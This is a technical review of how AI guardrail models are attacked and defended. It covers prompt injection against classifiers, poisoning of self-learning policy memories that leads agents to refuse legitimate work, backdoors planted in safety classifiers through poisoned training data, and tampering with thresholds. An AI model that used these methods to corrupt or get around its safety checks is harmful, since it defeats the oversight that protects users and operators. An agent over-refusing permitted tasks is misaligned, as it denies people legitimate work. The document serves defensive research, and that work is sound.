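Developers can keep hostile text away from a guardrail model by showing it little beyond the proposed action. Anthropic's auto mode classifier, for example, receives only user messages and tool calls. When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and tool outputs, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it didn't receive their messages.

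Google uses a similar design for the AI agent in its Chrome browser. A model called the Alignment Critic decides whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly. Google acknowledges that the critic has less context, but argues that its job is also simpler. However, the planning model may have read the page and may propose an action that the attacker wanted. The critic could approve that action if it looks consistent with the user's goal.

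Hiding the content also removes evidence. If the payment guardrail receives only the clerk's instruction and a transfer to an account, it cannot determine whether the agent took the account number from the supplier's record or the invoice, or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss of provenance in auto mode in exchange for resistance to injection.

However, more context later improved the same classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions during a two-week pilot, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Over all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those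 that the original had caught. The attacks were designed to find failures, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

These results are compatible because they involved different kinds of added context. Software can look up whether a repository is public, whereas an attacker may control the content of a web page or the agent's own explanation. The payment guardrail could likewise look up the account number in the supplier's record without reading the invoice agent's reasons for changing it. This works only when a trustworthy record exists. A model still has to read the invoice to check whether it describes the goods the company ordered.

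### The dynamic firewall study

Converting outside text into structured fields can let a model use the text without reading it in full. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, combined this with two other layers. They tested an assistant that planned a trip for a user. It could read the user's emails, calendar, medical data and purchase history, and it negotiated over several turns with an outside travel agent that might be malicious.

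The input firewall converts the travel agent's messages into fields such as items, costs and dates, and removes the sales talk. The data firewall uses a model to reduce the user's records to what the trip requires before the assistant sees them, so a full medical history might become "needs gluten-free restaurants". This model never reads the conversation with the travel agent, so the agent cannot influence it directly. The trajectory firewall does see the conversation when it checks the assistant's proposed answer against a set of rules. If the answer breaks a rule, the firewall has the assistant try again.

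The researchers ran simulations with honest and malicious travel agents, then had GPT-4 use the logs to write data and trajectory rules that distinguished acceptable behaviour from mistakes. These rules are "dynamic" because they come from simulations rather than being written by hand, and new simulations can refine them. The privacy tests compared a basic assistant, an assistant with extra instructions to stay on task, and one that also had the data and trajectory firewalls.

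| Share of runs that leaked | Health records | Past purchases | Earlier travel | Hotel access code | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic assistant | 70% | 42% | 42% | 30% | 25% |
| With extra instructions | 35% | 32% | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| With both firewalls as well | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The study's main result is a fall in leakage from 70% to less than 2% "at worst", which compares the worst category before the firewalls with the worst one after them. Leaks of health records fell from 70% to zero, and leaks of past purchases fell from 42% to 2%. Each experiment had 40 runs, so 2% probably means a single leak. Even zero leaks in 40 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

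The input firewall was not part of those privacy tests, but it helped when the travel agent tried to sell expensive extras. With the other two firewalls and rules from all the simulated users, the assistant bought an average of 0.50 unnecessary packages per trip. Adding the input firewall reduced this to 0.40 and halved how often the assistant chose an option that was not the cheapest, from 0.60 to 0.30.

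This early result comes from a narrow test with one model (GPT-4o), four invented users and one kind of task, and the researchers used a model to score most outcomes. They also pointed out that the input firewall is itself a language model and could be vulnerable to the text it converts.

In a later version of the study, the team addresses some of these limits. The design has one firewall for incoming messages and another for outgoing data, and ordinary code now checks that each converted message contains only permitted fields. The team ran 864 attacks on travel, property and insurance tasks with newer models. For travel planning with GPT-5, privacy attacks succeeded 88.5% of the time without protection. With the firewalls, the rate was 6.4% for the users whose simulations had produced the rules and 9.1% for other users. The newer tests support the basic design, but leakage was not always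 below 2%.

The team also compared the firewalls with a filter that either passed or blocked each item of data. When information was useful for the trip but private, attackers obtained it in 76.2% of attempts against the filter and 23.8% against the firewalls. The filter had to pass a useful item in full, while the data firewall could give a less precise version.

Structured fields did not prevent every leak or attack. Most of the remaining leaks happened because the rules allowed too much detail, such as an exact price where a range would have been enough. In most of the successful security attacks, the outside agent offered a product that was valid and relevant but not in the user's interest. An attacker can also put false information in a correctly formatted field, such as a thief's account number on an invoice. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that converting messages to structured fields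 may make this worse, because it removes pushy language that could have aroused suspicion. Each firewall also adds a short model call per turn, and each new domain needs its own rules.

### Hardening the model, its prompt and its output

If a judge has to read untrusted text, builders can try to separate the policy from the data by putting the policy in the system prompt, which many models learn to treat as more authoritative, or by marking the inspected content with reserved tokens. This adds little computation, but the model has to learn to respect the separation. In Kanwat's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard had its policy in the system prompt, yet one type of attack made it approve all 113 harmful items it had previously flagged. For another guard, Shieldstral, adding an instruction not to obey the content did not solve the problem. Reserved tokens around the content mostly changed the results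 by less than one percentage point.

Restricting the judge's output to "allow" or "block" has a more limited purpose. The code can reject any other answer, so the judge cannot pass hostile text to another agent in its explanation. But an attacker may need only the word "allow", which is a valid answer. A short answer also leaves no room for reasoning, and auto mode needed its second, reasoning stage to avoid blocking many harmless actions. Builders must also decide how to treat an invalid answer. Treating it as a block is safer for payments, but it lets anyone who can confuse the judge delay them.

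Adversarial training teaches a guardrail model to resist attacks by including them in its training data. Kanwat trained Shieldstral to score a whole text at least as high as the original model scored the text's most harmful part, so that adding harmless text should not lower the score. The success rate of attack types left out of training fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%.

Training lowered the guard's measured AUROC on ordinary inputs by at most 0.01. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The test was inconclusive on whether the trained guard was as good as the original. Training may reduce accuracy more where context legitimately changes the meaning. For example, a security bulletin that quotes an attack is harmless as a whole, but a guard trained to judge a text by its most harmful part may block it.

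The improvement also depended on the kind of attacker. The attacks left out of training shared a basic structure with those in it, but a search that could vary this structure and use the guard's score defeated the trained model on 47 of 50 items. On 26 of those 47, ordinary harmless text could also change the verdict, so the remaining weakness went beyond the attacks Kanwat had studied. Hiding the exact score from users would make such a search harder, but an attacker might still learn from repeated verdicts.

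Finally, builders can use different models for the judge and the worker, so that text optimised against one is less likely to work on the other. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* recommends a committee of models with different architectures. Kanwat's results give some support to the idea that an attack prepared for one model could fail against another. Of 52 types of attack, 44 reversed Llama Guard 3's verdict on more than half of the harmful items it had flagged, but only eight did so against Qwen3Guard. In RobustJudge's tests, however, the strongest attack also transferred best between judges. Different models can also make correlated errors. A second model brings another supplier, another set of updates and another threshold to test. If the company chooses a model only because it is different, the judge may be worse at catching fraud.

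## Poisoned memory in guardrails that learn from attacks

Retraining helped Kanwat's guard model resist more kinds of attack, but someone has to retrain it again whenever attackers find a new kind. Some newer defences adapt without retraining by keeping written notes on past attacks and consulting them during later tasks, much as the payment guardrail consults its record of earlier cases. An attacker may be able to poison those notes just by attacking the system.

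### How Self-Evolving Defense learns

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes SED, a system that turns successful attacks on an agent into written rules, or policies. SED changes only the agent's system prompt, not its model's weights. Each policy has a name, a description, a scope, a list of signs to look for, a list of responses and a note on the harm it should prevent. Outside influence can enter at every stage of the learning cycle.

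| Stage | What SED does | How an outsider might influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Records the user's request, the agent's actions and what its tools returned | Hostile text in an email or web page becomes part of the record |
| Judge | Has a language model label the whole record harmful or harmless | The model reads the hostile text too, which may contain false evidence |
| Write | Has a model turn a harmful record into at most three policies | The attacker chooses the example from which the model generalises |
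| Store | Files each policy in a tree, with general policies above specific ones | New policies can lead SED to merge or broaden old ones |
| Retrieve | Adds up to three policies relevant to the next task, and the general ones above them, to the agent's prompt | Extra policies compete for the three places |

SED stores only the records that its judge labels harmful and discards harmless tasks and refusals. It updates its memory after a task ends, so an unfamiliar attack usually has to succeed once before SED can learn to stop it. SED then relies mainly on the agent to follow the policies. On one benchmark, Le and colleagues also ran a check that could block a tool call before it took effect.

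On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools while reading content that may contain injections, SED cut the attack success rate from 49.0% to 0.42%, and the agent still completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks, the same share as before. In a series of adaptive attacks on another model, 23.4% succeeded without a defence. That fell to 13.4% when Le and colleagues froze SED's memory after the first 100 harmful requests, and to 9.4% when SED kept learning. An operator who switches off learning to prevent poisoning would therefore lose some protection.

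### How one attack led to an over-broad rule

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) tested whether an attacker could use this cycle to make SED refuse legitimate work. They used AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, where an agent reads messages, invites people and manages channels. The attacker could place text where the agent would read it but had no access to SED's memory.

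A hidden instruction led the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. SED's judge correctly labelled the episode harmful, and SED wrote a policy in response. The policy should have told the agent to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted content, but it could instead treat membership changes themselves as unsafe.

The protected agent ran on a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did the judging and wrote the policies. Noor and Jiang compared SED after this one episode with SED whose memory held a different, ordinary injection instead, so any difference came from the membership attack rather than from having a memory at all. They then froze both memories and gave the agent five legitimate membership and invitation tasks and four unrelated ones, repeating everything ten times.

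The agent solved all 50 legitimate membership tasks without the poisoned episode but only 18 with it, and each of the ten runs with the episode included at least one refusal. It still completed all the unrelated tasks. The original injection failed in all 60 attempts, although it had succeeded in all six when the agent had no SED memory.

The attack therefore reduced availability by causing over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, but it did not weaken the defence against that injection. In the finance assistant, a doctored invoice might redirect one payment, and SED might respond with a policy against any change of bank details. That policy would block the same trick, but it would also prevent honest suppliers from switching banks. Because all other payments would still go through, the company might not notice the problem until a supplier complained.

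The size of the effect is uncertain. The agent solved 36% of the legitimate tasks in the first batch of ten runs (95% confidence interval 24–50%) and 52% in the second (38–65%), so the intervals overlap. In a pilot with three runs, it solved 26.7%. But every run in both batches had at least one refusal. If the runs are independent, a split of ten out of ten against none out of ten would arise by chance about once in 90,000 experiments.

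That is strong evidence that the attack worked in this setting, but the ten runs repeated the same five tasks in one simulated workspace, with one model writing all the policies. The 60 failed injections repeated a single attack in six places, so they don't show how the poisoned SED would respond to a different attack.

One poisoned episode was enough for the full effect, and further ones did not broaden the policy. The effect was also hard to undo. As the agent continued with harmless work, its success rate on legitimate tasks recovered to roughly 60–65%, but Noor and Jiang never saw SED delete the policy. Requests to add several people at once remained a problem.

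### Why harmful examples alone teach too much

A guardrail cannot learn the boundary between harmful and legitimate requests from a single attack. Suppose an attack uses untrusted content to request a change to a channel's membership. A policy of refusing all membership changes would stop it, and so would a policy of refusing only those requested by untrusted content. The two policies differ only on membership changes that do not come from untrusted content, which are the legitimate ones.

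SED keeps no record of legitimate requests, so its memory contains no evidence against the broader policy. It doesn't store refusals either, so it learns nothing if the agent later refuses an honest request.

This can also happen without an attacker. Noor and Jiang found that SED's judge sometimes labelled legitimate but sensitive work as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague, summarising a restricted channel for someone with access, or updating a field. SED could then learn a restrictive policy from an episode where nothing had gone wrong, which they call self-poisoning. They did not measure how often it happens, and it did not affect the comparison runs, which solved all 50 tasks.

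Le and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in their own tests on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless agent tasks. When they gave an agent 14 policies that SED had learned from 11 harmful episodes, the share of harmless tasks it refused rose from zero to 5.1%. When SED went on learning during the harmless tasks, the agent's score fell a little further, from 64.7% to 63.1%. Some of these tasks had a legitimate goal but involved a step that looked harmful by itself, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labelled them harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar tasks.

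Even if the judge wrongly flagged only one harmless task in 1,000, a company whose agents handled 500 tasks a day would send SED a mistaken lesson every two days on average. Not all of these lessons would produce an over-broad policy, but Noor and Jiang's experiment suggests that one can be enough.

### Agents that resist the first injection

The attack on SED works only if the agent first obeys an injection, because otherwise SED has no harmful episode to learn from. Noor and Jiang tried two injections, one in the Slack workspace and one in a simulated bank, eight times each per model. Nemotron obeyed 15 of the 16 attempts, gpt-oss-120b obeyed 13, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 obeyed none. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was not in this test, but it resisted all 16 attempts in a separate banking test.

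The full attack also led to over-refusal when gpt-oss-120b was the protected agent, but the effect was weaker and more variable because SED sometimes wrote a suitably narrow policy.

An attack that fails 16 times could still succeed later. Zero successes in 16 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%, and this attacker needs to succeed only once. At a true rate of 5%, 20 independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. A more resistant agent reduces the danger but also needs SED's lessons less, so the agents that would gain most from SED are the most exposed to this kind of poisoning.

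### Five direct attacks that failed

Noor and Jiang also tried to corrupt SED more directly, with five attacks on different stages of its cycle. All of them failed.

| Attempt | Stage attacked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the attacker's instruction into a policy | Write | The model wrote a defensive rule and did not copy the instruction |
| Add memories to crowd out a useful policy | Retrieve | The useful policy still ranked high because SED retrieves by relevance |
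| Add related policies so that SED combines them into an unsafe one | Store | SED kept or strengthened the defensive rule |
| Put false evidence of harm in a tool's output | Judge | The judge was right in all ten cases |
| Divide harm among steps that look harmless | Judge | The judge recognised the harm in all three cases |

The judge seems to have relied on what the agent did and ignored unsupported claims in the text. That is encouraging, but ten and three cases are very small samples. Zero successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 26%, and zero in three with about 63%. Attacks designed to mislead other model judges have succeeded far more often. Over-generalisation is therefore the main weakness that Noor and Jiang found in SED, but these results don't establish that the other stages are secure.

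### Two ways to narrow a rule

Both repairs that Noor and Jiang tested use legitimate requests to show where a policy should stop applying. The simpler repair gives the policy-writing model a matching benign example, which someone has to choose, alongside the harmful one.

The other repair, the broadness check, tests a new policy before SED saves it. A model generates eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action, including adding one person, adding several and inviting someone from outside. Its only inputs are the attack and the proposed policy, not the tasks used for evaluation. The policy counts as too broad if another model call finds that it would reject these requests. Ordinary code also rejects any policy that covers adding, inviting or granting access but has no condition about who made the request.

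SED then gets up to two attempts to narrow the policy. The check accepts a version that is no longer too broad and still detects the original attack. If neither attempt produces one, SED logs the case and keeps the narrowest version that still detects the attack, favouring security over availability.

| Legitimate membership tasks solved | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned SED | 52% | 44% |
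| With a matching benign example | 82% | 72% |
| With the broadness check | 88% | 60% |

The original injection still failed in all 60 attempts under each condition, for both models. On Nemotron, the matching example recovered 30 of the 48 percentage points lost to poisoning, and the broadness check recovered 36. That difference could be due to chance, and on gpt-oss-120b the matching example recovered more. The figures for gpt-oss-120b are harder to interpret because the number of trials is unclear. Noor and Jiang counted only the two tasks it could solve reliably, but ten runs of two tasks could not produce 44% or 72%.

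The broadness check had a clearer advantage on requests to add several people at once. Nemotron completed these in eight of ten runs with the check and three of ten with the matching example. One example can show only one kind of legitimate request, whereas the check generates several. Over the ten runs, SED proposed 25 policies. Fifteen were already narrow enough, the check narrowed nine more, and one remained too broad.

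Neither repair restored the original 100%. In some cases the agent refused a user's request because it closely resembled the attack, even though the policy correctly exempted requests from the user. A better policy cannot fully solve this problem, since the agent's model still has to interpret the policy. Noor and Jiang suggest that future defences also test how a new policy changes the agent's behaviour before storing that policy permanently.

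The check's code looks for actions such as adding and inviting, so companies would need to adapt it to their own work. A payment guardrail, for example, would need a version that looks for transfers and changes of bank details. Noor and Jiang didn't test the repairs against an attacker who knew about them. Such an attacker might try to disguise an injection as a user request, because the narrower policy exempts those requests.

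### Membrane's two-sided memory

The matching example came from an earlier defence, Membrane. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate guard that reads each request and returns "safe" or "unsafe" before the protected model acts. Each entry in its memory describes both when to block a kind of attack and when to allow a similar but harmless request. For the finance assistant, an entry might block a change of bank details that appears only in an invoice, but allow one that the supplier's known contact has confirmed.

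Membrane learns from pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless. If the guard lets the harmful one through or blocks the harmless one, a model can create, revise or delete an entry. Unlike SED, Membrane can therefore learn from an over-refusal, for example by extending the part of an entry that lists what to allow. Ordinary code rejects badly formed or duplicate entries.

Paired learning reduced false refusals even when nobody was poisoning the memory. When Choi and colleagues removed it, the average false refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm. HarmBench consists of harmful chat requests, so they supplied the harmless ones themselves.

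They then tested poisoning on HarmBench with two kinds of attacker. The first could corrupt the feedback Membrane learns from, but false entries still had to go through the normal learning process. At a 20% poisoning rate, an attempt to make the guard accept harmful requests raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 2.5%, and a separate attempt to make it refuse harmless ones raised the false refusal rate from 10.8% to 15.4%. At 10% poisoning, neither rate changed.

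Most of the damage was again to availability. Even the attack meant to make the guard more permissive raised false refusals, from 5.0% to 9.2%. But the samples appear to be small. The published percentages fit 240 requests per condition, and at that size the increase from 2.1% to 2.5% would be a single request.

The other attacker could write entries directly into the memory. At the same 20% rate, this raised the false refusal rate to 32.1%, while the attack success rate never exceeded 2.5%. Choi and colleagues countered this attack by giving unvetted entries a lower weight in retrieval. The guardrail then retrieved no injected entries, and the false refusal rate fell back to 10.8%.

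The arithmetic shows why this worked so completely. Membrane compares a request with an entry by cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, and ranks the entries by

score = *w* × (1 + cosine similarity) / 2

A vetted entry has *w* = 1, so even one unrelated to the request, with a cosine similarity around zero, scores about 0.5. An unvetted entry with *w* = 0.1 scores at most 0.1, even if it matches the request perfectly. As long as the memory holds enough vetted entries to fill the results, an unvetted one has almost no chance of appearing.

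The ban applies only to entries that bypass the learning process. Entries that Membrane learns normally keep their full weight, even if they are based on corrupted feedback. The lower weight would therefore not stop an attack like the one on SED, where the defence itself writes the harmful rule. Choi and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knew the guard's prompt and could target the part of an entry that specifies what to allow.

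### Judging memories by content and origin

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about weighting memories by their provenance, the record of where they came from. It tested Aegis, the author's own product, which stores what an assistant has learned from earlier conversations. With this memory, an assistant answered 85.0% of 120 test questions correctly. Adding 360 false memories, about 1.2% of the total, reduced that to 30.0%.

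Aegis screens new memories before storing them. Its filter had detected 83.2% of the injections in a set of tool outputs, but it blocked none of 360 false memories. These were ordinary sentences containing a wrong fact, such as the number of playlists a user had. Karunanidhi argues that a filter generally cannot detect such an error from the text alone, because the text must be checked against the right answer.

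An over-broad policy poses the same problem. For example, the policy "Refuse requests to change a channel's membership" contains no hostile instruction and reads like cautious security advice. Its fault appears only when someone compares it with legitimate requests, as the broadness check does.

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) uses a different screen, which flags new entries that are unusually similar to past requests. A poisoned memory has to resemble the requests it is meant to affect, or the system won't retrieve it. In tests with three attacks, combinations of defences caught every poisoned entry without a false alarm. But replacing words with synonyms let poisoned entries evade detection while remaining just as easy to retrieve. In a guardrail's memory, the method might also flag good rules, since they too have to resemble the requests they govern.

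Since screening missed the false memories, Karunanidhi turned to how Aegis ranks them. Its score is a weighted sum, which includes *w*ₛ times the memory's similarity to the question and *w*ₜ times a trust value. That value is 0 for untrusted sources and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. With everything else equal, an untrusted memory ranks higher only if its advantage in similarity is greater than

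0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ

With the product's default weights, *w*ₜ = 0.15 and *w*ₛ = 0.60, this threshold is 0.175. The false memories used much the same words as the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so they still ranked above the true ones. Accuracy was 31.7%, not significantly different from the 30.0% without weighting. Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%.

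Two further tests showed that the higher trust weight can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the answers are in untrusted memories. In the first, most of the untrusted memories were harmless but not needed to answer the questions, and excluding them all raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%. In the second, there was no poison, but the memories that contained the answers were untrusted. The assistant could no longer retrieve any of them, and accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%.

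Karunanidhi concludes that this kind of weighted sum has no useful setting, at least where similarity scores are distributed as they were in these tests. A low trust weight lets poisoned memories through, and a high one excludes all untrusted ones. Karunanidhi recommends limiting the number of untrusted memories retrieved, but has not built or tested such a limit. The results come from one product and one way of measuring similarity, so other systems would have different thresholds.

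The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they excluded different things. In Membrane's test, the low weight applied only to poisoned memories, so excluding them removed nothing useful. Karunanidhi's higher weight also worked well when the untrusted memories were dispensable, but it failed when they contained the only answer. A guard that loses an unvetted rule still has its vetted rules and its model's judgement, whereas an assistant that loses the only record of a fact cannot answer the question.

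Provenance weighting therefore suits a guardrail whose useful lessons all come from vetted sources. If a company also imported unvetted attack reports from its partners, a weight of 0.1 would suppress the good reports along with the bad. Choi and colleagues did not measure that loss.

SED presents a harder problem because its useful lessons come from attacks. An attacker has influenced the episode behind every policy it learns from a prompt injection. Giving these policies a low weight would weaken the protection SED is meant to provide, but giving them full weight would admit the over-broad ones. Operators cannot tell useful policies from over-broad ones by their origin, so they have to test what each policy blocks. There may be few enough policies for people to help with this testing. In one series of 1,424 coding tasks, SED reduced 96 harmful episodes to 23 policies, and a reviewer could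 check each one against a list of requests that the agent must still accept.

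## Tampering with a guardrail's training data, settings and updates

Reviewers can check SED's policies because they are short written rules. Guardrails also depend on parts that nobody can check by reading, such as a model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). Other parts, such as a threshold in a settings file, are easy to read but also easy to change. An attacker who alters any of these parts can corrupt the guardrail before it inspects any messages.

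### Who can change a guardrail

Guardrail builders usually start with a base model, a general language model that another organisation has trained. They fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Then they write a policy, set thresholds and release updates as attacks change. The people who have access and the traces that tampering leaves differ from stage to stage.

| Stage | Who can change it | What a corrupted change can do | Evidence it leaves |
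|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The publisher, or someone who replaces the file on a download site | Pass a hidden fault to every guardrail built on the model | A different checksum (a fingerprint of the file) if someone swapped it after publication; none if the original was corrupt |
| Labelled examples | Annotators, owners of websites that supply text, outsiders whose attacks the company collects | Teach the wrong verdict for one kind of input | The examples, if the company has kept them with their origin |
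| Fine-tuning | Staff and contractors who run the training | Add examples or replace the finished weights | Training logs, and a repeat run that gives a different model |
| Policy file | Policy authors, administrators, any agent with write access | Permit a forbidden action or forbid a legitimate one | A readable difference between two versions |
| Thresholds | The same people and agents | Change many verdicts at once | One altered number and a shift in the share of requests blocked |
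| Updates | Whoever controls the release system | Replace any of the above on every machine | A release log, unless the attacker can edit it |

Tampering leaves the clearest traces in policy files and thresholds, where comparing two versions shows exactly what changed, and the weakest in the model, because corrupted weights look the same as uncorrupted ones.

### Backdoors in a safety classifier

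A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when the input has a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a topic or a writing style. If the payment guardrail had a backdoor triggered by one obscure product category, it would approve fraudulent invoices for that category but catch other fraud as well as before.

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted such a backdoor in a guard model with 1 billion parameters by poisoning 10% of its training data. The backdoor raised the share of toxic prompts that the guard labelled safe from 45.03% to 82.87%, or by about 38 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed, from 92.72% to 92.74%, so checking it would not have revealed the backdoor to the guard's owner.

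The damage depended on the attacker's access to the training data. Tong and colleagues also poisoned a model that scores answers from 1 to 5 and measured how often it gave the attacker's poor answers the top score. With a rare word as the trigger, an attacker who could only put text on websites succeeded 1.25% of the time. One who also controlled labels, as a dishonest annotator might, succeeded 25% of the time, and one with full control of the training data succeeded 93.8% of the time. With a writing style as the trigger, however, the annotator's attack succeeded more often than the one with full control, 85% against 62.5%. Each figure comes from only 80 prompts.

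A backdoor can also protect one person. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) tested two models fine-tuned to sort security alerts, using training data poisoned so that they would dismiss one user's malicious alerts. Both poisoned models classified all of these alerts as benign. They scored 82.7% on the ordinary validation set, compared with 96% and 86% for the same models trained on clean data. A team with a clean model for comparison might have noticed the drop, at least for the first model, but a comparison with the model before fine-tuning would have shown accuracy rising about 4.5-fold. The clean versions missed 20% and 71% of the targeted user's alerts, so the second model was unreliable on them even without an attack.

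A guardrail model may also contain a backdoor before the company trains it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hubinger and colleagues that backdoors can persist through later safety training. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), describes backdoors that stayed active after further fine-tuning on other data. It also lists a method that prepares a model before release so that the backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model. A company could test such a model after downloading it, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model.

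### Poisoning through collected attacks

The attackers in those experiments needed some control over training data. An outsider can gain it if the company trains its guardrail on attacks collected from users. One such scheme, Rapid Response, collects new jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules) that get past the guardrail, has a language model write variants of them, and fine-tunes the guardrail on the variants. This helps the guardrail recognise an attack in other forms, but it also adds more examples based on the attacker's submission to the training data.

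*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a prompt injection inside a submitted jailbreak could corrupt the training variants produced from it. The attacker could not alter harmless examples or labels. Each submission produced about three variants, so 18 submissions were enough to poison roughly 1% of the 6,000-example training set.

The poisoning could make the guard reject harmless requests of a chosen kind. When Huang and colleagues targeted five academic subjects in turn, the guard wrongly flagged an average of 77.8% of questions on the targeted subject and 4.7% of those on other subjects. For some text formats, it flagged every harmless question. Another version of the attack planted a backdoor, which made the guard miss up to 96% of harmful inputs that contained the trigger. The backdoor worked even on kinds of jailbreak that the guard had just learned to catch.

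Huang and colleagues say that Anthropic uses Rapid Response among its production safeguards, but they tested Meta's Llama Guard 4 in a research set-up. They used Google's Gemini models to write the variants because GPT and Claude models refused the task. The results therefore show a weakness in this kind of pipeline, not a successful attack on Anthropic's. A deployed pipeline might also filter the variants or have people inspect them before training.

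Adding clean training data may not weaken a poisoning attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that when chat models were fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, a backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. If guard models behave similarly, an attacker would not need to submit ten times as many poisoned examples when a company collects ten times as much clean data.

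### Why passing ordinary tests does not rule out a backdoor

Ordinary tests measure average accuracy, and inputs with the trigger hardly affect the average. Let *p* be the share of test cases that contain the trigger, *a* the accuracy on the other cases and *b* the accuracy on the triggered ones. The measured accuracy is

*A* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*

Suppose the guard is right in 95% of normal cases but always wrong when the trigger is present, which happens in one case in 10,000. Its measured accuracy is then 94.99%. A random test of 1,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of including a triggered case, and a single error on such a case would look like the guard's ordinary errors.

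Huang and colleagues trained their poisoned guards until the guards classified at least 90% of held-out examples correctly for every type of jailbreak, so they would have passed a test that required 90% accuracy on each type. The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* concludes that benchmark performance alone cannot guarantee a judge's integrity and that its training data, annotation process and scoring rules all need protection.

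A defender can instead search for the trigger. To test such searches, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models in *ToxScreen*, including classifiers that label harmful prompts safe when the trigger appears. In these tests, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to provoke the behaviour produced general-purpose jailbreaks but never found the trigger.

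A simpler method did find the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they caused the bad behaviour. They had included the real trigger among the candidates, and the search still needs about 3.6 million model responses. If the trigger could be any pair of those tokens, there would be 576 million candidates, and if it could be a topic or writing style, no list would cover every possibility. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although some poisoned models could be detected because they had become unusually easy to jailbreak in general.

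Builders may be able to weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger. Tong and colleagues averaged the weights of two judges fine-tuned from the same base model. The rate of top scores for the attacker's answers fell from 93.8% to zero, and the judge's agreement with a reference model on ordinary answers rose from 45.0% to 53.8%. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor less and lowered agreement to 35.0%. They did not report this test for the guard model. If the backdoor were already in the base model, both judges would inherit it, and averaging might preserve it.

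### What lowering a threshold does

An attacker can weaken a guardrail without any training by changing its settings. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an attacker who edits the shared configuration of NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding guardrails to applications. The attacker lowers the confidence setting of a jailbreak check from 0.90 to 0.50, which lets many jailbreak attempts pass.

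The example is hypothetical. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats from descriptions of multi-agent systems, and a certified specialist reviewed them for plausibility and accuracy. Their entry for this threat does not define the confidence setting, so it is unclear what lowering it would do.

| What the number means | Effect of lowering it from 0.90 to 0.50 |
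|---|---|
| Block if the jailbreak score is at least this high | The guard blocks more, adding inputs that score between 0.50 and 0.90 |
| Allow if confidence that the input is safe is at least this high | The guard allows more, adding inputs with a safety confidence between 0.50 and 0.90 |
| Send the decision to a person if confidence is below this number | People review fewer decisions |

Only the second definition clearly produces the effect that Nguyen and colleagues describe. The first works like the payment guardrail's threshold, so the same edit would tighten the check. An auditor who sees only "0.90 to 0.50" in a change log can't tell whether the edit tightened the check. The auditor could find out by running the same recorded requests at both settings and comparing the verdicts.

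Their second example is clearer. A rule requires a manager to approve refunds above 500 dollars, and an attacker raises the limit to 50,000. Every refund between the two amounts then goes through without a manager's approval. A reviewer can understand this change without knowing how a model calculates its scores, because the rule is written in dollars and includes what happens above the limit.

The third definition in the table appears in *JevBreak* (2026), a study of attacks that steer models' decisions. A person reviews decisions with a confidence below 0.85. On four of the seven systems tested, an attacker could steer at most 4.9% of confident decisions without triggering a review. On another, GLiNER2.5, the figure was nearly 90%, because the model remained highly confident after the attack changed its answer. Replacing the model in an update can therefore weaken the protection even if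 the threshold stays the same.

Attackers may also get operators to loosen a setting. In the *JevBreak* tests, failed attacks still pushed 66–91% of the attacked confident decisions below a confidence of 0.85, enough to flood the review queue. A company with too few reviewers might respond by lowering that threshold. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that false alarms from a poisoned guard may lead the defender to accept a less sensitive setting. In both cases, the log would show an authorised employee making an approved change.

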